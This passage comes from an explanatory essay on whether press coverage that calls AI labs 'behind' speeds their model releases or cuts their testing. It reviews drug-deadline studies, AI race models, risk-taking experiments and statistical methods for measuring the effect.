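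They also made a rough estimate of the harm. Regulators in the United States and Europe approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug approved in another month has about 1,200 reported adverse effects. An extra 20% for each December drug comes to about 18,500 reports a year. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives roughly 1,400 deaths a year. Under other assumptions, the figure is as high as 9,000. But faster approval also gets useful drugs to patients sooner, and the estimate doesn't include the lives this saves.

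The 20% figure is not a reliable estimate for chatbots, because drug regulators review years of clinical trials and don't compete to sell the product. An AI company can also repair some faults quickly after release, as Microsoft did with Bing chat. Still, the study makes it more plausible that a deadline can weaken a review even if nobody lowers the official standard. This is a reason to worry when companies fit in a launch before a holiday or a rival's conference, whether or not the press has called those companies slow.

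Cohen and colleagues also suggest why hurried regulators approve drugs instead of rejecting them. An agency can point to the drugs it has approved, but nobody sees the injuries it prevented by rejecting others. Similarly, when an AI company holds back a model, nobody sees the harm that this prevented.

### Which AI companies should be most sensitive?

Alphabet's founders, Page and Brin, control the company through shares with extra votes, and Mark Zuckerberg has similar control of Meta. Microsoft has no controlling founder. He and Tian's results suggest that managers whom shareholders can't easily remove feel less outside pressure, so we might expect bad press to have less influence at Google and Meta than at Microsoft. But Alphabet's poor results and share price in 2022 should have made Google more sensitive to bad press when it announced Bard. The research doesn't show how to weigh these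 two effects against each other.

OpenAI had enough outside directors to fire Altman in November 2023, and according to Bednar's findings, such a board should pay attention to the press. But the board learned of ChatGPT only after its release, and Altman returned within days of being fired, so the board probably had less power than its formal independence implied. Anthropic set up a trust to choose a majority of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. That should also make Anthropic's board more responsive to outside opinion, though the company's rapid growth in 2026 would have made criticism easier to ignore.

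The labs' finances allow a clearer prediction. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was trying to raise money while its revenue was flat and Anthropic was outselling it. OpenAI had no public share price to soften or worsen the effect of bad news, but investors would have been deciding what it was worth. From Bednar and colleagues' results, we would expect coverage to have influenced OpenAI more than Anthropic. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra during this period, but an early release would have been just as consistent with the research.

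## Do competitors take more risks when they are behind?

The studies of bad press mostly covered scandals and poor profits, whereas a company that reads it is falling behind learns its place in a race. Researchers have studied how competitors respond to knowing their place, using mathematical models, games played for money and sports tournament records. A competitor that is behind has a reason to take risks, because playing safe will probably leave it behind. But it may instead decide that it can't win and stop trying, and a leader may also take risks if a rival is catching up.

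### A race in which safety costs speed

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

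The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that ruins everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI gets built. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

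Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and both know this. The weaker team gives up safety entirely, since it has nothing to lose, and scores 1.2. The stronger team then chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because any more would bring its score below 1.2. It wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If the weaker team's capability were 0.7, the stronger team could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk would fall to 20%. The weaker team takes the greater risk in both cases, but any disaster would result from the safety the stronger team gave up to stay ahead.

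The model also shows why knowing the rivals' positions can be dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

- 0% if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if both teams know both

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, gains too little from cutting safety to justify the risk. When teams know only their own capabilities, weaker teams choose less safety. For example, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, while a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75. When teams also know each other's capabilities, two closely matched teams cut safety even if both are strong.

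This ranking depends on the values of enmity and maximum capability. If both are 0.5, the risk is 67% when the teams know each other's capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own, so public knowledge is the safer of the two. Complete ignorance is still safest, with a risk of 50%.

Enmity is easier to change than capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studied a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits. If the winner gave half of its prize to causes that all the teams valued as much as their own success, effective enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the leader in the first example could double its safety level to 0.6. On this view, being behind is dangerous mainly when losing would be very bad for the team.

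### Believing you are behind

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager gave the weaker side some chance of winning and varied how much a small lead matters, which they call decisiveness. In their model, when even a tiny lead decides the race, it is more dangerous for both sides' capabilities to be public than for each side to know only its own, at least if enmity is high. When luck matters more, public knowledge is safer, because a team that is far ahead has less need to cut corners and a team that is far behind has little to gain from it.

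Inaccurate reports that a competitor is behind can start the same kind of race as accurate ones. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. Soviet leaders encouraged this belief, with Nikita Khrushchev boasting that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States responded with a rapid buildup. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

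In the case of Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, the news was accurate. After its launch in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. An American satellite test failed that December, and the United States launched its first satellite in January 1958. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. Coming second is also more dangerous for a government racing for weapons than for a company selling chatbots.

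*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between countries, finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country behind isn't very capable, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### Why the theories disagree about information

Three models from 2026 lead to different conclusions about openness, largely because they deal with different kinds of information. The first concerns warnings. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned the public about a danger, but it also told competitors that it had built a model capable of causing it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines when such a warning would make a rival speed up.

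In this model, the rival weighs the gain from catching up against the downsides of hurrying, including a higher risk of an accident. Suppose the gain is 10 if the other lab has advanced and 2 if it hasn't, and the downside is 6 either way. The rival should then hurry if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other lab has advanced. A warning can make the rival hurry by raising its estimate above 50%, even though the warning also confirms the danger. If the lead were too large to overcome, the news would discourage the rival instead.

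Ding points out that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. But OpenAI says it began work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumors that somebody else had made a breakthrough. Although this was a research project and not a product launch, it shows how quickly OpenAI can react to news of a rival's progress.

At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a technology forward. The further they go, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Above a certain level of risk, each firm would rather stop, but only if the other does. The paper considers whether a firm can see that its rival has stopped.

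If two firms can each see at once when the other stops, both stop in time, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and have no reason to go on. If they find out slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind for a long time, so both may continue until there is a disaster. But when the firms only partly trust each other, faster news can lead each to wait for the other to stop first.

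The third model lets labs share the research itself. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs race from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Going faster also makes a catastrophe more likely, but each lab considers only a third of the danger it adds. The racing labs finish in 18 months. Under a rule setting the same pace for all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

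If every lab published its findings immediately, they would all slow to that same pace without a rule. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also move every other lab forward, so a lab would have to consider all of the danger it added. Gan notes that, in practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

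These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model also treats the labs' safety effort as fixed and compares labs that are level, so it can't show whether a lab that is behind would test less.

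Press coverage that describes a lab as falling behind is closest to the kind of information in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. OpenAI could learn from an article about Gemini 3 that it had lost the lead, but not how Google had built the system. Such an article adds competitive pressure, as publishing the research would, but doesn't share the methods, which would remove the reason to race. It also doesn't show whether a rival has slowed down, which a cautious company would most like to know.

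It is unclear how much a small lead matters in the AI race. Customers can switch chatbots in minutes and the lead changes often, which suggests that it matters little. But a leaderboard has only one first place, and a fraction of a point can decide who gets it, so coverage based on rankings may make a small lead look more important than it is. In these models, competitors cut safety most when they think a small lead will decide who wins.

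### An experiment with Safe and Unsafe moves

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people to play a racing game for money through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analyzed the choices of 338 of these players. Each ran an imaginary company and raced against one other player. In every round, each player chose a Safe move of 1 step or an Unsafe move of 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further when it ended won 100 points, worth £2.

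Players also earned a little in each round, 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their moves differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore always earned a player more in that round, but it raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out everything the winner had earned in the race. That chance was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With the 60% ceiling, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20% chance of losing everything.

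The researchers registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose Safe more often with the 90% ceiling than with the 60% ceiling, and expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict their moves. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both ceilings, and their attitude to risk made no detectable difference. The researchers added the 10% ceiling after seeing how the first groups had behaved, and those players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

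The findings about rivals and falling behind come from exploratory analyses, which did not test preregistered predictions. The clearest pattern was a response to the rival's last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. When another analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall, the coefficient fell to 0.282 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the apparent response may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

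The evidence on position is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about 26%, so players who were behind took more risks. The coefficient was −0.296, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect.) When the researchers left the player's first move out of the analysis, the coefficient was −0.238 and the p-value was 0.113, which is not significant.

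The effect of position also depended on what the player had just done. The analysis includes an interaction, a term that lets one effect change with another, and its value was +0.466. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, we add this to −0.296 and get +0.170. Being ahead then went with more Unsafe play. Adding up the published coefficients for all four combinations gives the following:

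| Moves in the previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Change in the odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

The paper's title presents falling behind as the driver of unsafe development. That description therefore fits only players who had just played safe, and players chose Unsafe more than half the time. When the researchers left out the interaction terms, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though that result wasn't significant at the usual level either.

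The rules of the game make position hard to interpret. A player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, and being one step ahead meant having made two more Unsafe moves. Reckless players would therefore tend to be in front, which could explain the positive coefficients. Anyone who was behind had a rival who had taken more risks, so apparent fear of losing may be a response to the rival's earlier moves. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their coefficients don't isolate cause and effect. They also built a simulation in which some players copied the rival's last move and others always made the same choice. It reproduced the differences between the three ceilings fairly well, although none of the simulated players responded to position.

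If companies behave like these players, a rival's visibly rushed launch should worry us more than an article about who is ahead. Coverage could still matter by making it known that the rival rushed.

### Close behind or far behind?

An experiment on investors comes closer to isolating the effect of a ranking. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, tested 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risks when they saw a ranking, even if their rank didn't affect their pay. Students took more risks only when there was a prize for doing well. According to a later article, *Social motives and risk taking in investment decisions*, these rankings were anonymous, so the professionals weren't trying to impress anyone.

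This is the best evidence here that being told you are behind can by itself change behavior. It also shows that we can't safely assume experienced people would be calmer than students. But these professionals made investment decisions alone, while a release decision involves many people.

Risk-taking also seems to depend on how far behind a competitor is. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied professional weightlifters, who must announce a weight before trying to lift it. The announced weight shows how much risk they meant to take, whether or not they succeed. Those just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. In a working-paper version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, risk-taking increased from first place to sixth, then fell among lower-ranked athletes.

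If AI companies behave similarly, coverage should have more effect on a close second than on a company that is far behind. Apple's long wait to release its new Siri would fit this pattern, though the company had other reasons to wait. But not every study finds that competitors take more risks when they are behind. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* found no evidence of this among professional teams in a two-stage contest.

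### Does it pay to release early?

In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) studied open models on Hugging Face, where developers often adapt a popular model and publish their own version. They took the 100 most downloaded base models from each month of 2024 and traced the versions that other developers released within a year. After removing likely spam, they had 66,935 versions of 805 base models. They compared how many likes each version had received by February 2026, adjusting for downloads of both the version and its base model.

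Versions got roughly 3% fewer likes for each month of delay. Doubling the number of competing versions released in the same week was associated with about 4% or 5% fewer likes. The drop with delay appeared in 11 of the 12 monthly groups, but the drop with crowding was less consistent.

This gives developers a reason to hurry, but later versions also had less time to collect likes before the researchers counted them. Adjusting for downloads may only partly correct for that. The study didn't measure how long anyone tested a model, how safe the models were, or whether a developer had hurried. Liu and colleagues borrowed their approach from Hill and Stein's study of protein research, which could measure quality directly. It found that scientists finished the most promising projects faster and did them less well, because more teams were competing. Researchers can't tell from likes whether the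 same thing happens to AI models.

### From a player to a company

In the experiment, only a player who won or tied could have a setback, so Unsafe moves carried no penalty for a player who finished behind. A company that releases a faulty product can suffer even when it is behind. Google was widely seen as behind when Bard made its telescope error, and Alphabet's shares still fell sharply. A company that is behind therefore has more reason for caution than a losing player in the experiment.

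A company could be less careful than the players because its users can bear much of the harm from a bad release, whereas the players' setbacks hurt only themselves. The game's small prize may also make it a poor guide to a decision worth billions of dollars, since higher stakes increase both the reward for winning and the loss from a mistake.

The players in the experiment were anonymous and would not meet again, whereas a company has to sell its next model to the same customers, and those who lose data to a badly tested agent may leave. Its lawyers can also warn that releasing a model with a known fault would look terrible in court. Players had two minutes for each move and decided alone, with no one to overrule. Before a release, a company's testers and managers have weeks in which to object, though their objections don't always succeed, as Google's reviewers found with Bard.

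Companies also have more choices than the game's two, Safe and Unsafe. A player who was behind could narrow the gap only by choosing Unsafe in a round when the rival chose Safe. A lab that is behind can cut prices, move staff from other projects, announce something it will release later, or ship a smaller model while it repairs the main one. Some of these responses let it compete without testing any less.

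Finally, each player saw the exact positions on a screen after every round. An AI company sees several rankings that disagree, along with its own sales figures and unreleased models. Executives who know that a better model is nearly ready can dismiss an article about falling behind more easily than a player could dismiss the positions on the screen.

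## Can the effect of coverage be separated from that of competition?

No published study seems to have measured whether press coverage changes when AI companies release their models or how long they test them. Researchers have mostly studied what happens after a release. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracks opinions of chatbots on Reddit before and after new models come out, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looks at share prices around 65 releases. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* covers the decision to release, but only with a mathematical model, in which the desire to be first leads companies to release earlier than would be best for society. Liu and colleagues used real release dates from Hugging Face, but they studied crowding among developers, not press coverage.

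In the closest precedent, *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, Erfle and McMillan (1990) compared the prices of large American oil companies with those of less visible firms during the 1979 oil crisis. Television coverage of the crisis influenced the large companies' relative prices for home heating oil, but not for residual fuel oil, a heavy fuel that few households buy. The same companies sold both fuels, so a general change in the oil market is a less likely explanation.

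An AI study could make a similar comparison between a company's famous chatbot and its obscure products for developers. But a rival's new chatbot also threatens the famous chatbot most, so the comparison wouldn't remove the effect of competition.

### Why coverage and haste appear together

A rival's launch is the main confounder. If a study compared months when the press often described a lab as falling behind with other months, it would largely be comparing the weeks after a rival's launch with quieter times.

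Rushing a release can cause coverage, since staff who know about the rush may talk to reporters. An article may then appear a few days before the launch and look like its cause, as with The Verge's report on GPT-5.2. *Determinants of Network News Coverage of the Oil Industry* (Erfle and McMillan, 1989) found that television coverage rose and fell with changes in gasoline prices, so the oil companies' own conduct may have attracted some of the attention.

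Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* describes the same problem in foreign aid, where officials may alert the press to disasters they already want to relieve. In its example, influential politicians had spoken out about the crisis in Somalia before television covered it, though people often attribute the American intervention there in 1992 to television.

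Reporters also write more about rushed launches than calm ones. Suppose coverage has no effect, and 10 of the 50 launches that follow heavy coverage of a lab as falling behind are rushed, as are 10 of 50 other launches. Reporters are already investigating the labs they have called behind, so they might uncover eight of the first ten rushed launches and only two of the second ten. Then 80% of the known rushed launches would have followed heavy coverage of the lab as falling behind.

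News coverage can be very selective. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage would have to kill about 39,000 people to be as likely to appear on American network news as a volcanic eruption that killed one.

Finally, a company may release early to prevent bad coverage, as Google may have done with Bard. A count of published articles would miss this effect, because if the company succeeds, nobody writes the articles.

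### What could settle a single case?

The first thing to check is whether the coverage appeared before the decision to release. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, calls this kind of check a hoop test. An explanation has to pass it to survive, but passing doesn't prove the explanation right. Several of the best-known stories about Google's and OpenAI's haste fail this test because they appeared after the decisions they described.

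An email in which an executive moved a launch forward and cited an article as the reason would be a "smoking gun" in Collier's terms, and would confirm that coverage played a part. Not finding such an email would weaken that explanation only somewhat, because an executive can react to an article without mentioning it. A launch that follows a week of bad press is what Collier calls a "straw in the wind", which makes the explanation a little more plausible. Several such launches are stronger evidence than one.

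The kinds of evidence available differ a good deal in what they can show. Roughly from strongest to weakest, they are:

| Evidence | What it can show | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Dated internal documents | The planned date, when it changed and the reason people gave at the time | Leaders write memos to motivate staff, and may expect leaks |
| Sworn testimony | Who made a decision and what they told others | Witnesses forget, take sides or work for a competitor |
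| Several independent unnamed sources | That a date moved or that staff objected | The sources may share a grievance or have heard the same rumor |
| One unnamed source | What other reporters should try to confirm | The source may want to stop a launch or promote it |
| Executives' public statements | What the company wants customers and investors to believe | Executives want to look quick to investors and careful to everyone else |

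English judges have similar reasons for preferring documents. *The Importance of Contemporary Documents* (Hill, 2021) quotes a 2013 judgment in which Mr Justice Leggatt advised judges in commercial cases to place "little if any reliance at all" on witnesses' recollections of conversations. Leggatt wrote that memories of past beliefs are especially unreliable, because people revise them to fit what they believe now. An executive's memory of why they chose a launch date is of this kind. If they later decide that a rival's model was overrated, they may honestly remember never having worried about it.

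Documents can mislead too. Hill warns that a person who realizes they are in the wrong may start writing down excuses almost immediately. A launch schedule from before anyone expected a dispute is therefore better evidence than a memo written after the launch went badly. If a company would normally have recorded a change of date but can't produce the record in court, a judge may draw conclusions from its absence.

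The ranking has exceptions. An executive's admission that hurts the company may be stronger evidence than an internal memo that flatters its writer. Cross-examination can also expose a witness's weak account, but nobody can cross-examine an anonymous source.

### A statistical model of release dates

Even a perfect email would explain only one launch. To estimate how much coverage matters in general, researchers could follow several companies from November 2022 and test whether releases became more likely after journalists had called a company behind. A suitable tool is the Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here it would describe how long a company waits between releases:

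h(t) = h₀(t) exp(b₁ coverage + b₂ rival launch + b₃ benchmark gap)

- **h(t)** is the hazard, roughly the chance that a company releases a model on day t after its previous release, given that it hasn't done so already.
- **h₀(t)** is the baseline hazard, the chance on that day if the three factors in the brackets were all zero. It would usually be low just after a release and rise as the next model neared completion.
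- **Coverage** is a monthly score, such as the share of articles about the company that describe it as behind. In the simplest version, it is 1 in months of heavy lagging coverage and 0 in other months.
- **Rival launch** is 1 if a competitor has released a major model in the past 30 days and 0 otherwise.
- **Benchmark gap** is the number of points by which the company's best model trails the leader's on an independent index.
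- **b₁, b₂ and b₃** show how strongly each factor changes the hazard when the other two stay the same. The function exp turns them into multipliers, so a b₁ of 0.69 would mean that heavy coverage doubles the chance of a release.

Suppose that b₁ is 0.1, b₂ is 0.5 and b₃ is 0.05. For a company with heavy lagging coverage, a recent rival launch and a gap of four points, the terms in the brackets would add up to 0.1 + 0.5 + (0.05 × 4) = 0.8, which makes a release 2.2 times as likely as the baseline. Without the coverage, it would still be twice as likely. If a study left out the rival's launch and the gap, much of their effect would be wrongly attributed to the press.

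The coverage score would be the hardest part to get right. Researchers would need to count a syndicated story once and separate reporters' judgments from insults by rival executives. They would have to leave out stories that reveal a decision to hurry, because the decision led to that coverage. They would also need to use articles published while the company could still change its plans. For GPT-5.2, that probably means the two weeks before the code red.

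Much of the work on the benchmark gap has already been done. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses Epoch AI's archive, starting from 24 benchmarks, to find when eight leading labs improved their best scores. The data are uneven, with Meta appearing on only 9 of the 20 benchmarks in the main analysis. Independent scores are still preferable to those in launch posts. Chan argues in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that leading labs' announcements mislead journalists and other labs about who is ahead.

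Conferences cause another difficulty. *The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) shows mathematically that a deadline makes a regulator's approval rate jump, and that this can badly bias estimates from models like Cox's. AI companies have no legal deadline for a launch, but Google plans announcements for I/O and OpenAI for DevDay. If journalists also publish more stories about who is behind before these events, researchers might think the stories caused launches that were already planned for those dates. To account for this, they could add a term to the model for the days around each conference.

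The model would still omit some of what executives know, such as private sales figures and rumors about unreleased models. OpenAI seems to have hurried ChatGPT's release because of a rumor about Anthropic, which would not have shown up in any benchmark. If rumors like this also reach journalists, the estimate of b₁ will be too high. Random mistakes in scoring the articles would tend to make it too low.

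### How many releases would a study need?

The number of releases a study needs depends mainly on how large an effect it is trying to detect. CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations* gives a formula that the statistician David Schoenfeld published in 1983. With the usual standards, it becomes:

releases needed = 7.85 / [p(1 − p)(ln HR)²]

Here p is the share of time companies spend under heavy lagging coverage, HR is the hazard ratio, the number by which heavy coverage multiplies the chance of a release, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

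Suppose companies spend half their time under heavy coverage, so that p(1 − p) is 0.25. If coverage doubles the release rate, (ln 2)² is 0.48, and the study needs about 65 releases. If coverage raises the rate by 25%, (ln 1.25)² is 0.05, and the study needs about 630.

These numbers apply only if coverage is unrelated to the other factors, which is clearly false. Hsieh and Lavori's *Sample-size calculations for the Cox proportional hazards regression model with nonbinary covariates* (2000) corrects for this by dividing the number by the share of the variation in coverage that the other factors don't explain. If rivals' launches explain half of that variation, both numbers double, to about 130 and 1,260.

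The smaller effect is more realistic. If a company released a model every 60 days on average and its chance of release was constant, a 25% higher rate would shorten the average wait to 48 days, while a doubled rate would shorten it to 30. The 12-day reduction from the 25% increase is close to the likely shift for GPT-5.2.

Epoch AI's public dataset is large but poorly suited to measuring small shifts in release dates. It lists 3,731 models, of which Epoch AI classes 1,128 as notable and 138 as frontier models, but it goes back to 1950. Epoch AI defines the frontier by the computing power used in training, so a prominent model trained with relatively little of it could be left out. The dataset's single date field may contain the date of a paper, an announcement or a release. When only the month is known, Epoch AI enters the 15th, which is too imprecise for measuring a shift of ten days.

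More selective lists of releases are much shorter. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* counts 29 frontier releases from five companies and 36 from other developers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) counts 47 major releases from eight labs. Even if coverage were unrelated to rivals' launches, a study of 29 releases could reliably detect an effect only if coverage nearly tripled the release rate.

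Researchers could add minor releases, but these attract less coverage, and the company may not care much about their dates. They would also have to decide what counts as a separate release, since OpenAI launched o3 and GPT-4.1 within days of each other. And the releases aren't independent, because one impressive model can hurry four competitors at once. Such a study could detect a very large effect of coverage, but it might miss one that moved launches by only a week or two.

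### When other news crowds out AI

A natural experiment might separate coverage from competition more cleanly. It would need something that changes the amount of coverage by chance without changing how good the rival's product is. Eisensee and Strömberg used a similar approach to study 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002, asking whether American aid was less likely when other news kept a disaster off television.

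In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting and not the storm, and the American government gave the victims of the storm no relief. A similar storm had killed 250 people about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which made relief available.

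To test this across all the disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg used the dates of the Olympic Games and a daily measure of how busy the news was, the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast spent on its first three items. When that figure was 2.4 minutes higher, a disaster's chance of coverage was 4 percentage points lower and its chance of relief was 3 points lower. If busy news affected relief only by displacing stories about the disaster, then for every 4 disasters that lost coverage, about 3 lost relief as a result.

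Their full estimate was similar, with coverage raising the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points. That estimate applies only to disasters that the networks would cover on a quiet news day but not on a busy one. Across all disasters, the average effect was probably no more than 16 points, because the worst disasters receive relief anyway and many small ones never do.

An AI study could use rivals' launches in place of disasters. If a competitor released two equally good models, one in a quiet week and one on the day of a major earthquake, the second should produce fewer stories about who has fallen behind, while the competition would be the same. If companies hurried less after launches that got less coverage because of other news, coverage would be a likely reason for the difference.

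An AI study would have to rely on surprise news events, because companies know the dates of predictable ones like the Olympics and can plan around them. Politicians seem to do so. *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2021) found that American presidents are more likely to sign executive orders just before days when other big stories dominate the news, at least when another party controls part of Congress. The pattern appeared with predictable news but not with surprises. Companies manage their timing too. Baloria and Heese (2017) found that firms facing the threat of slanted coverage held back bad news and released it afterward.

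Even a surprise news event, such as an earthquake, could affect the launch date directly. A company that wants attention may postpone its launch until the earthquake is off the front page, and researchers could wrongly attribute the delay to a lack of bad press. They could reduce this risk by using only events that had faded from the news before the company was likely to launch. A stock market crash or a war would be a poor choice because it could also change a company's finances or its supply of chips.

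An earthquake also probably wouldn't remove much of the relevant coverage. Technology websites don't have the half-hour limit of the old evening news, and their reporters don't cover earthquakes. An unexpected event might keep an AI story off the front page that directors and customers see, but not out of the specialist press that executives read. A model as important as Gemini 3 would get plenty of coverage in any week.

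The small number of launches would then be an even bigger problem. If surprise news explained 5% of the variation in lagging coverage, the study would need roughly 20 times as many releases as before, or about 1,300 to detect even a doubling of the release rate.

### Which disclosures would help most?

Companies could make the question much easier to answer by recording their planned release dates. The most useful record would contain the first date management approved, each later change and the reason given at the time. Researchers could then measure how far a release date moved instead of inferring it from the gaps between releases.

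Comparing launches with their planned dates could greatly reduce the number of releases needed. If launches ordinarily miss those dates by about two weeks in either direction (a standard deviation of 14 days), a simple comparison of launches under heavy and light coverage would need about 43 releases to detect a 12-day difference. The earlier calculation, which used release dates alone, required about 630. If launches ordinarily missed their planned dates by a month, the number would be closer to 200. Researchers would still have to adjust for rivals' launches, which would raise these figures.

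A company wouldn't want competitors to see its planned release dates, but it could give them to an auditor and publish them a year later. The auditor would need to receive them before the coverage appeared, because a company could otherwise invent an original date that made its release look ahead of or behind schedule. It would also help if companies always reported the dates of the announcement, the limited release and the general release separately.

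A company could state in its system card when staff and outside testers received each version, how many hours they spent testing it, and whether it was the version released to the public. A list of planned tests that the company dropped or shortened would be even more revealing.

Researchers who lack testing records could count the faults that emerge after release. The 2008 study of American drug deadlines looked at later withdrawals, manufacturing changes and label changes, according to the Harvard Gazette. For AI, researchers could count model withdrawals and emergency limits like those Microsoft put on Bing chat. But more people use and examine a famous model, so they find more of its faults, and a study would have to compare models with similar numbers of users.
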